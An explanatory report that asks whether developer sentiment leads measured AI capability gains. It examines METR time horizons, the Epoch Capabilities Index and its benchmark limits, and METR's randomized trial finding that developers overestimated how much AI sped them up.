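# Practitioner sentiment as a leading indicator of AI capability gains

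## What would make practitioner sentiment a leading indicator?

Practitioner sentiment is what people who use AI in their work say about its quality and usefulness in forums, surveys or interviews. Much of it comes from software developers, who took up AI tools early and argue about them in public. A leading indicator changes before the thing a forecaster wants to predict, as building permits change before the number of finished houses. Practitioner sentiment would be useful as a leading indicator of AI progress because developers post their verdicts within hours of a model's release, while a controlled study can take months. But those verdicts also reflect novelty, mood, price and brand loyalty.

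In late 2025, many developers who had held a low opinion of coding agents announced within a few weeks that the agents had suddenly become much better. Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. A forecaster who had expected AI to keep improving at its recent rate then had to decide how far to revise the forecast. The forecaster had reason to distrust the developers' reports, because METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had found in early 2025 that developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

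### What "better" can mean

A developer who calls AI "better" may mean any of four things. Capability is what a model can do on a defined task under stated conditions. Performance is how well the model does in real work, with unclear instructions and old code. Productivity is how much the user gets done in a given time, and value is what the finished work is worth.

Suppose a researcher wants an interactive dashboard for her data. A new model passes more of a benchmark's dashboard tasks than its predecessor, so capability has risen, but it has as much trouble with her undocumented files as the old one did. The next model reads the files and produces a working dashboard. Performance has now improved, but she spends the hours she saves on coding checking the numbers, so her productivity doesn't change. Later she learns to check quickly and makes five dashboards in the time one used to take,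 but her project needed only one, so the value of her work hardly changes.

The dashboard comes from METR, which used it to explain a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models why the two numbers diverge. A person divides a fixed number of hours among tasks, and when AI makes some tasks faster, she does more of those. Her speedup on the tasks she did before AI understates her gain because it leaves out the benefit of switching. Her speedup on the tasks she does now overstates it because she took up some of them only once AI made them faster. Cunningham and Whitfill call the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks", which AI makes many times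 faster while the value of the person's work rises far less.

A large speedup on some tasks can produce a much smaller gain in overall output. METR (2026) examined an estimate, based on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, in which AI cut the time for a task by 80%, a fivefold speedup. Under a standard economic approximation, the gain in output is the logarithm of the speedup multiplied by the affected tasks' weight in total output. With a weight of 0.11, the gain is about 17%, and METR considers even this figure likely too high. METR (2026) later considered a researcher who produces eight times as much code. In the Cobb-Douglas model, the simplest METR considers, the gain in value depends on how much code matters relative to thinking, writing and running experiments. If code carried a third of the weight and everything else stayed fixed, eight times the code would double the value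 of the researcher's work.

So developers can report their own experience accurately and still mislead a forecaster, who wants to know about capability and hears about productivity.

### Signals and yardsticks

Forum posts are the fastest practitioner signal and probably the hardest to interpret. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, classified Reddit posts from a collection of 668,000. The share of negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, a period in which the company went from the first ChatGPT to GPT-5.1. The negative share for Anthropic fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27%. The level of complaint therefore doesn't measure the general state of AI capability.

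Researchers can also measure sentiment from what developers type to an AI system while they work. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of this method, warns that sentiment scores reflect how the user perceives a response rather than whether it is correct, and that the user's personality and stress affect the scores.

Surveys put the same questions to many people, but the results depend on who replies, and about 2% of the people METR emailed did. Self-reported speedups express opinion as a number, but respondents have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. Adoption and spending show what people do, which is harder to fake than what they say, though discounts and employers' orders also affect both measures. Staff at AI companies use models before anyone else can, so their reports could come earliest, but they also have a stake in the answer.

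Practitioner sentiment can be compared with benchmarks, randomized controlled trials (RCTs) and observed output. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one scale, and METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR counts standardisation and easy repetition among the strengths of benchmarks, and doubtful relevance to real work among their weaknesses. An RCT randomly assigns people or tasks to work with or without AI, which gives a cleaner estimate of AI's effect but costs much more. Observed output, such as the volume of code that a company's developers produce, covers far more people and tasks, but the people who use AI most differ from those who don't in ways that can also affect output.

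### Early relative to what?

A leading indicator changes before its target, a coincident indicator changes with it, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Which label applies to a measure depends on the target. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists capability evaluations as leading indicators of whether AI could automate AI research, but the same evaluations lag the capability they measure, since a model must be built before anyone can test it.

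The claim that developers "saw it first" is ambiguous. A company might finish training a model in March and release it in June. If developers praise it on release and an independent group publishes its measurement in August, the praise comes two months before the measurement but three months after the model gained the capability. That praise helps a forecaster who wants to know where AI stands today. It helps forecast where AI will stand next year only if praise for today's model predicts how good the next one will be. It is less clear why it should, since developers who have only used released models have no direct view of unreleased ones.

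Economists have met the same ambiguity in consumer sentiment, the optimism or pessimism that households express about the economy. Fuhrer, writing in the *New England Economic Review* in 1993, treated "forecasting the present" as a separate use of sentiment data. The University of Michigan published its sentiment index at the end of each month, weeks before the official figures on output and employment. Fuhrer found that this head start improved forecasts only slightly. If a forecast of consumer spending from older data had an average error of 1%, adding the current sentiment reading reduced the error to 0.96%.

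### How to test an indicator

A useful signal should move in the right direction, and its big moves should go with big moves in capability. It should also lead by enough time, and consistently enough, for someone to act on it. It should give few false alarms, where sentiment jumps and nothing follows, and miss few turns, where the pace of capability changes and sentiment gives no warning. Consumer sentiment gave a well-known false alarm in 1991. Confidence rebounded strongly in the first half of the year and some economists expected spending to revive, but, as Fuhrer recounts, the American economy grew only 0.9% in the second half.

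The hit rate and the false-alarm rate together determine how far a forecast should move. Suppose a forecaster gives a marked acceleration a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, and that waves of enthusiasm accompany 60% of accelerations and 30% of ordinary periods. Enthusiasm is then twice as likely in an acceleration, so observing it doubles the odds to one to two and raises the probability to 33%. These rates are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the example shows why even a fairly good signal may justify only a moderate change in the forecast.

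Sentiment must also add information that benchmarks don't already provide. This test is easy to forget, and it is the one sentiment most often fails. If a record score comes out on Monday and developers cheer on Tuesday, the forecaster should already have updated the forecast on Monday.

The lead-lag regression puts this test into a formula. With quarterly data and four quarters of history it reads:

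Δcₜ = a + b₁Δcₜ₋₁ + … + b₄Δcₜ₋₄ + d₁sₜ₋₁ + … + d₄sₜ₋₄ + eₜ

Here Δcₜ is the growth of capability in quarter t, such as the change in the best ECI score, and sₜ₋₁ is practitioner sentiment one quarter earlier. The constant is a, the b's are the weights on capability's own recent growth, the d's are the weights on past sentiment, and eₜ is the unexplained remainder. The forecaster fits the equation once without the sentiment terms and once with them. If sentiment helps predict growth, the second version explains a noticeably larger share of the variation in growth (a higher R²), and the d's differ from zero by more than chance would produce. Regressing sentiment on past capability growth shows whether sentiment follows capability instead.

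The equation uses growth because any two series that climb for years will correlate, even if they are unrelated. The analyst must also decide whether to date a capability gain by the model's release or by the publication of its score. With the publication date, sentiment can pass the test just because practitioners reacted to the model before its score was published.

### The precedent of consumer sentiment

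*Does Consumer Sentiment Forecast Household Spending?* (Carroll, Fuhrer and Wilcox, 1994) applied this kind of regression to the Michigan index, to predict growth in household spending instead of capability. According to *Does Consumer Sentiment Predict Regional Consumption?* (Garrett, Hernández-Murillo and Owyang, 2003), past sentiment alone explained about 14% of the variation in spending growth, and it added about 3% when the equation included other forecasting variables. Fuhrer's earlier account of the same project, with data from 1954 to 1990, reported that sentiment explained 12% alone and added 5% to what past income and spending explained. In both sets of figures, ordinary economic statistics already accounted for most of sentiment's apparent predictive power.

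Income, unemployment, inflation and interest rates together accounted for roughly 70% of the variation in the sentiment index, so households were largely reporting conditions already visible in public data. The remaining variation did help predict spending, but the three economists found little evidence that optimism itself made people spend. Sentiment predicted spending because it predicted income, perhaps because people hear about layoffs and smaller paychecks at work before the government counts them. If practitioner sentiment has independent value, it most likely also comes from this kind of early, firsthand knowledge, since developers may notice that an agent can now finish a kind of job that no benchmark contains.

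The wording of the questions mattered. Bram and Ludvigson (1998), in *Does Consumer Confidence Forecast Household Expenditure?*, added interest rates and share prices to the baseline and compared the Michigan index with one from the Conference Board, a business research group. The Michigan index then added nothing to forecasts of total spending, while the Conference Board's added 9%. Questions about jobs in the respondent's own area did best, and the only question comparing people's present situation with their past was nearly useless. By analogy, "which jobs do you now hand to an agent?" may be a better survey question than "has AI improved since last year?", though nobody seems to have compared them.

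Between 1982 and 1989, the better index cut the typical error by 14% in forecasts of quarters not used to fit the model, but its advantage shrank in the early 1990s. Ludvigson's *Consumer Confidence and Consumer Spending* (2004) reviewed the evidence and judged the independent contribution of such surveys to be relatively modest. The Kansas City Fed's *Forecasting with Feelings* (2025) compared thirty years of spending forecasts made with and without sentiment and found them much alike. The Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) put the average correlation between the Michigan index and annual spending growth at 0.69 before 2020 and near zero since. A change in the survey may explain part of the drop, because it moved from telephone to web in 2024 and its respondents became noticeably gloomier. The populations of forums and developer surveys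 change faster than that, and usually no one records when.

### Too few turns

Economists reached these modest conclusions with far more data than is available for AI. The period from 1954 to 1990 contains 148 quarters, during which seven American recessions began. The period from 2023 through 2026 contains only sixteen. The first four are needed for lagged values, which leaves twelve observations to estimate the nine coefficients in the formula above, so few that the equation will fit almost any data.

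Daily forum posts add observations of sentiment, but AI progress has changed pace only a few times, however often sentiment is measured. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, reports a possible change of pace, since a forecast made in September 2024 from the earlier trend would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. Even if there have been three such changes, which is a generous count, a signal that goes up or down at random has a one in eight chance of predicting all three correctly. Among twenty random signals, an analyst should expect two or three with a perfect record.

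The turning points in measured capability are themselves uncertain, because the tests change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) traces 52 of the 71 quantitative measurements it assembled on AI progress to a single METR programme, so a flaw in that programme's tasks would affect most of the record. METR has also revised its time-horizon test. Costa's fit to the seven models with scores on both versions suggests that a doubling on the old version corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Joining the two series without correction would therefore show an acceleration caused by the change in the test. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch of the scale would take about 31 models with scores on both versions.

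For now, a regression cannot settle whether practitioner sentiment leads capability. The evidence has to come from single episodes where we can establish which model people were using, what they said about it, and what anyone had measured by the time they said it.

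## How well do benchmarks measure what AI can do in real work?

To find out whether developers noticed a gain early, a forecaster needs to know when it happened. Much of the evidence comes from METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which both rely mainly on tasks that a computer can mark automatically. A lot of real work can't be marked this way, so users can fail to notice a rise in a model's score or notice an improvement that no score reflects.

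### How METR estimates a time horizon

To time each task, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete it as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates. The professionals don't know the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire two hours, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI agent then attempts every task six times.

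METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve often used for probabilities, to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records METR's estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks that take them 25 minutes. Those two points determine METR's curve of success rate against task length, which gives GPT-5 a chance of about 66% on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task. The curve averages very uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results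 on the rest.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks in METR's original set, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the model failing every task between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. It also criticizes forecasters for drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 task samples.

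### How ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale

Two models often have no benchmark in common, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced the method behind ECI to get around both problems. ECI uses the same kind of curve as the time horizon, but it places whole benchmarks on the scale instead of single tasks, and it works out their difficulty from the scores themselves:

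expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a large table of results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

The slope matters because a ten-point gain on one benchmark can reflect much more progress than a ten-point gain on another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

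ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as a step from 85 to 100. Errors in the underlying benchmarks also affect ECI. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* mentions a 43% error rate among problems in the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI corrects for known errors by rescaling scores so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%.

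### The two series since 2024

METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the doubling time then fell to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At the 2024 pace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes implies that the best models at the start of 2024 had a horizon of perhaps ten or fifteen minutes.

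GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. In December METR added Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models behind that winter's change of opinion among developers, at 4 hours 50 minutes. METR's David Rein discusses that figure in a podcast interview, AXRP's *47* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Faisal (2026), citing an article in *The Information*, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

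A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold. *METR Time Horizons* had already given the tenfold figure early in 2026 and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast pace to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and predicted that the effect would fade once this training took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

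On the revised test that METR (2026) introduced in January, the doubling time is still 196 days when fitted to the whole period since 2019. Only the recent models show the four-month doubling time. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the results and found that several growth curves fit them about equally well, so the data can't show whether progress follows a steady exponential or something faster.

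ECI has risen too. Its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, reported scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched a few days later. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, ECI rose by 19 points while the time horizon grew about seventeenfold. Both figures describe the same progress, but a reader who sees only one of them could get a very different impression of its size.

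### Where METR's tasks ran out

A test is saturated when the best models solve so much of it that their scores no longer show which is better. METR's software tasks were nearly saturated by early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 tasks in the set that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on the longest tasks, estimating the task length at which the model would succeed half the time was largely guesswork, and METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't support estimates above 16 hours.

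Longer tasks take more skilled work to build. Timing three experts on a single week-long task takes about 120 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, notes that completion times for the long tasks are more often guessed than measured. Errors in those guesses cause errors in the time horizon.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. They concluded that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. They added tasks far longer than the old ones, and open-ended tasks that call for judgment. In one open-ended task, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable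 Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A plausible cause of the gap between the two kinds of task is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check each answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is much harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue. Automatic benchmarks also need answers that a computer can check, so they concentrate on the kind of work where AI companies can train their models most effectively. A forecaster who extends the benchmark trend to all work will probably expect too much.

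### When a passing score isn't finished work

METR's main tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which are closer to ordinary work. In follow-up research, it found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the same kind of output as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

When a benchmark scores software patches only by running tests, it can count a patch as a full success even though the project's maintainer would send it back. Tests check whether code behaves correctly in the cases their author thought of. The maintainer also cares whether the patch follows the project's conventions, whether it includes documentation and its own tests, and whether someone else will be able to change it later.

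Data from inside OpenAI also suggest that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. The best public models have a similar success rate on METR tasks that are about a work week long, more than ten times the length. OpenAI's results also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

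Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work by converting ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and comparing them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, while Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data works out at about 12 minutes.

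These ratios are probably less reliable than they look. The long horizons in Naam's comparison are extrapolations from ECI rather than METR measurements. Naam also addresses the objection that some of the tasks staff give to agents may be impossible. If 15% of them are, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall, and may manage that only on very short ones. The gap at 50% success is less sensitive to this problem, and OpenAI's 46% figure suggests that this gap is still large.

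Epoch AI tested AI more directly by giving six models real tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, which included the two models at the top of ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model can fail that standard and still save an employee hours, so this result limits claims about replacing people more than claims about helping them.

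Even a perfectly accurate time horizon wouldn't show how much time AI saves a developer. METR (2026) points out that to measure this, researchers would need to know how long the developer spends writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand.

### Right once or right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model gets a task right on a single attempt. A user who wants to hand over work also needs to know whether the model will get it right again when the task is repeated or slightly reworded. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

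The researchers calculated the chance that four answers chosen at random from the six are all correct. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its ordinary score is 83%, but its consistency score is 33%, because only five of the fifteen possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. A model gets full credit for a family only if it passes this test on all four variants, which means sixteen correct answers.

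The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the family test. Small differences between models on single answers became large on the family test. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on the family test (63.0% against 92.4%).

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give it about a 70% chance of sixteen correct answers in a row. It did much better because it kept failing the same few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong. Users can learn to avoid the questions a model always gets wrong, but not easily, because a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on its close variants.

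To expose weaknesses, Kelly and colleagues chose exam questions that at least one model from an earlier group had answered incorrectly, so the failure rates don't carry over to everyday use. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and the models worked without tools, so the exam is a poor guide to coding in particular. Kelly and colleagues also cite research that is more relevant to agents, in which consistency improved more slowly than accuracy on several agent benchmarks. When that happens, scores can rise quickly while users still complain, with good reason, that they can't rely on the product.

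### How benchmarks understate progress

There is also good evidence that benchmarks lag behind what AI can do. When every leading model scores near 100% on a benchmark, the scores barely show which model is better. This saturation hides gains at the top of the scale, and it affects both ECI and the time horizon. Epoch AI includes a model in ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so the index depends on a steady supply of harder tests.

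Agents have also completed projects far beyond their measured horizons. By March 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, they had written a web browser and a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions. Cotra estimates that such projects would take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws, and the tasks were unusually well specified, so agents could easily check their own progress.

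Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for this. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess was that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. By March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. The November figure was about a work week, close to the top of the January range and well below the March guess, though METR had changed its tasks in between.

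Results also depend on what the AI is compared with. METR defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, but people also fail at long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest task at which an agent is still more reliable than METR's human testers. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The 1.9-month figure depends on how well the testers, who worked on unfamiliar projects, represent the people who would normally do the job.

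Public scores also leave out models that companies haven't released. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some releases. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic, but the estimate is based mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't check it against the public series.

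A model can also become more useful while its own abilities stay the same. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, returns the results and decides when it should try again. METR uses a fixed scaffold for each evaluation, but developers keep changing theirs, and by early 2026 some were experimenting with scaffolds that coordinate teams of agents. Cotra argues that long projects are easier to split up than short ones, so agents that can reliably handle two weeks of work might make progress on much larger projects by dividing them. METR's published score for the model would not reflect any such gain.

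Measures can disagree even about the same models. OpenAI's data on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, recently broke from their earlier trend, while ECI and a similar index called MCI did not. METR hypothesized in December 2026 that this gap arises because models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If that's right, a model can become much better at predicting text without an equal gain on long tasks.

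### What users notice and what only tests detect

Developers see how an agent handles the messy conditions that METR's clean tasks leave out. If a new agent can navigate an untidy codebase that earlier agents couldn't, developers may notice within a day. They also notice improvements in the scaffold.

Practitioners may react strongly to a change that looks small on a chart. Suppose an agent's success rate on routine jobs rises from 80% to 95%. A developer who gives it twenty jobs a week would see failures fall from four to one. When there were four, she had to check everything closely. Now she may start to hand over work she used to keep for herself, and tell her colleagues that the agent has been transformed. She would be describing her week accurately, even though the model's capability had risen no faster than before.

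Benchmarks are more useful than developers' impressions for identifying what caused a change. An evaluator can run an old and a new model on the same tasks with the same tools, while a developer often changes model, scaffold and prompting habits at the same time. Benchmarks can also cover abilities that most developers never use, such as advanced mathematics, and catch errors in code that looks right at first glance.

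Benchmarks are also much better than practitioners' impressions at detecting small differences between models. Suppose one model succeeds at 90% of a developer's tasks and another at 95%. If she tries each on twenty tasks, she should expect 18 successes from the first and 19 from the second, and luck could easily reverse the order. By the usual statistical standards, she would need about 430 comparable tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

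## Can developers tell how much faster AI makes them?

A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, so she never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized controlled trial that tested how well developers estimate AI's effect on their speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

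### How the trial worked

METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed bug fixes, new features and other work that the project needed anyway, and split large jobs into tasks of two hours or less where possible. They then forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.

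METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on the task. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. AI can raise those counts without raising productivity, because developers may write longer code or split the same work into more pieces. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks beforehand and measuring how long they took.

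The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When METR allowed AI, the developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and gave them basic training in Cursor.

The developers logged their active working time on each task, including time spent on revisions after another contributor's review. They also recorded their screens, which let METR check the logs. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the logged times and 25% based on the length of the recordings.

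To estimate AI's effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. The equation includes the forecast to adjust for difficulty, because harder tasks fell slightly more often into the AI group by chance. Developers had expected tasks in that group to take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the rest. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer. After the adjustment, they took 19% longer. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the adjusted figure.

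### What people believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had done so by 20%. METR also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. The economists predicted a cut of 39% and the machine learning experts 38%, so both groups were further off than the developers.

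The perception gap is the difference between the speedup people report and the speedup researchers measure. Suppose a task takes a developer 100 minutes without AI. At the trial's average rates, she expects it to take 76 minutes with AI, but it takes 119. Afterwards she says AI reduced the time by 20%, which would have meant 80 minutes. She reports saving 20 minutes when she actually lost 19, so the gap is 39 minutes, or 39 percentage points.

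The developer may know that she worked for 119 minutes. If she thinks AI reduced the time by 20%, she must believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. Her mistake could be in her estimate of the time she spent, her estimate of the time she would have needed without AI, or both.

The developers' forecasts went wrong mainly on tasks done with AI. The published averages imply that these tasks took around 135 minutes against a forecast of 87, while tasks without AI took around 100 minutes, close to the forecast of 106. The developers were still good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without.

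The developers could have noticed signs of a slowdown in their own records. They had expected the tasks in the AI group to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, but they spent well over two hours on average with it. The exit survey asked for one number to describe AI's effect on their speed across the whole study, and didn't ask them to compare their forecasts with their logs. METR held the exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task.

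### Why did they misjudge it?

Developers may not count the time they spend waiting for AI, but this is probably a small part of the gap between their estimates and the measured times. METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, reviewing output and sitting idle. Waiting for AI took about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up its output took about 9%. In the 119-minute example, a developer who forgot all of that time would still remember about 103 minutes of work, far more than the 80 her estimate implies. The labellers gave priority to shorter recordings, so these shares may be inaccurate for longer tasks.

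Work with AI may also feel faster because it takes less effort. In METR's trial, one developer reported less effort with AI, and another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which could be because they found it more comfortable or because they wrongly thought it saved them time. Becker and colleagues list reduced effort among the explanations with an unclear effect.

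An experiment outside programming also supports this. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had people do simple tasks such as arithmetic and short pieces of writing, some alone and some with a chatbot. Average effort on a seven-point scale was about a quarter lower with AI (1.74, compared with 2.36 without it). Average time fell only from 93.7 to 86.2 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who judged time by effort would overestimate how much time AI saved.

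Developers may also remember successes better than failures. One developer in METR's trial, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes), thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and solved it by hand. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so failures were common. METR didn't test which episodes developers remembered, and screen recordings can't show this.

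*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Ziegler and colleagues of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. Of the usage data examined, the share of Copilot's suggestions that developers accepted was most closely related to how productive they felt. If developers judge a tool by how often it gives them something they can use, they can easily miss the time they lose when it doesn't.

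Some of the time lost to AI comes after a developer has formed her opinion of it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who checks AI output for errors and trusts it m times as much as she should. She stops checking too early, which shortens her recorded time, but once missed errors are included, she loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes, where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If finding an error takes ten minutes and she trusts the AI three times too much, she loses about nine minutes. In METR's trial this loss was small, at least up to the point where the project accepted the work. Developers spent 15 minutes on changes after review when they had used AI and 9 minutes when they hadn't, and the difference could have been due to chance.

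The most basic problem is that nobody sees the same task done both with and without AI. *Counting the Bandages* points out that even a randomized study can't reveal AI's effect on a single task, though it can estimate the average effect and put limits on how often the tool helps. A developer who relies on her own experience has no control group. Nothing in METR's recordings contradicts this explanation, and it fits how little developers' estimates changed, from 24% to 20%, over many hours of work with the tools.

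In Yu and colleagues' last study, experience with AI made people worse at judging whether it would save them time. They assigned participants to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less inclined to agree that the tasks would be faster without it. The study was a single short session, so it doesn't show the effect of months of use.

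The misjudgment may have caused part of the slowdown. The developers could stop using AI whenever it didn't help, so it should have done little harm if they had recognised when it was slowing them down. Becker and colleagues list excessive optimism about AI as one of five likely causes. The others are the developers' deep knowledge of the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the unreliability of the AI's output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI didn't have.

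### Objections to the slowdown

Sixteen developers are a small sample. Becker and colleagues recalculated the uncertainty in several ways, and all but one gave similar intervals. The exception gave a somewhat wider interval. Since the main interval starts at 2%, a slightly wider one would include no effect. They also estimate that three quarters of the developers worked more slowly with AI, so the average doesn't come from one or two extreme cases.

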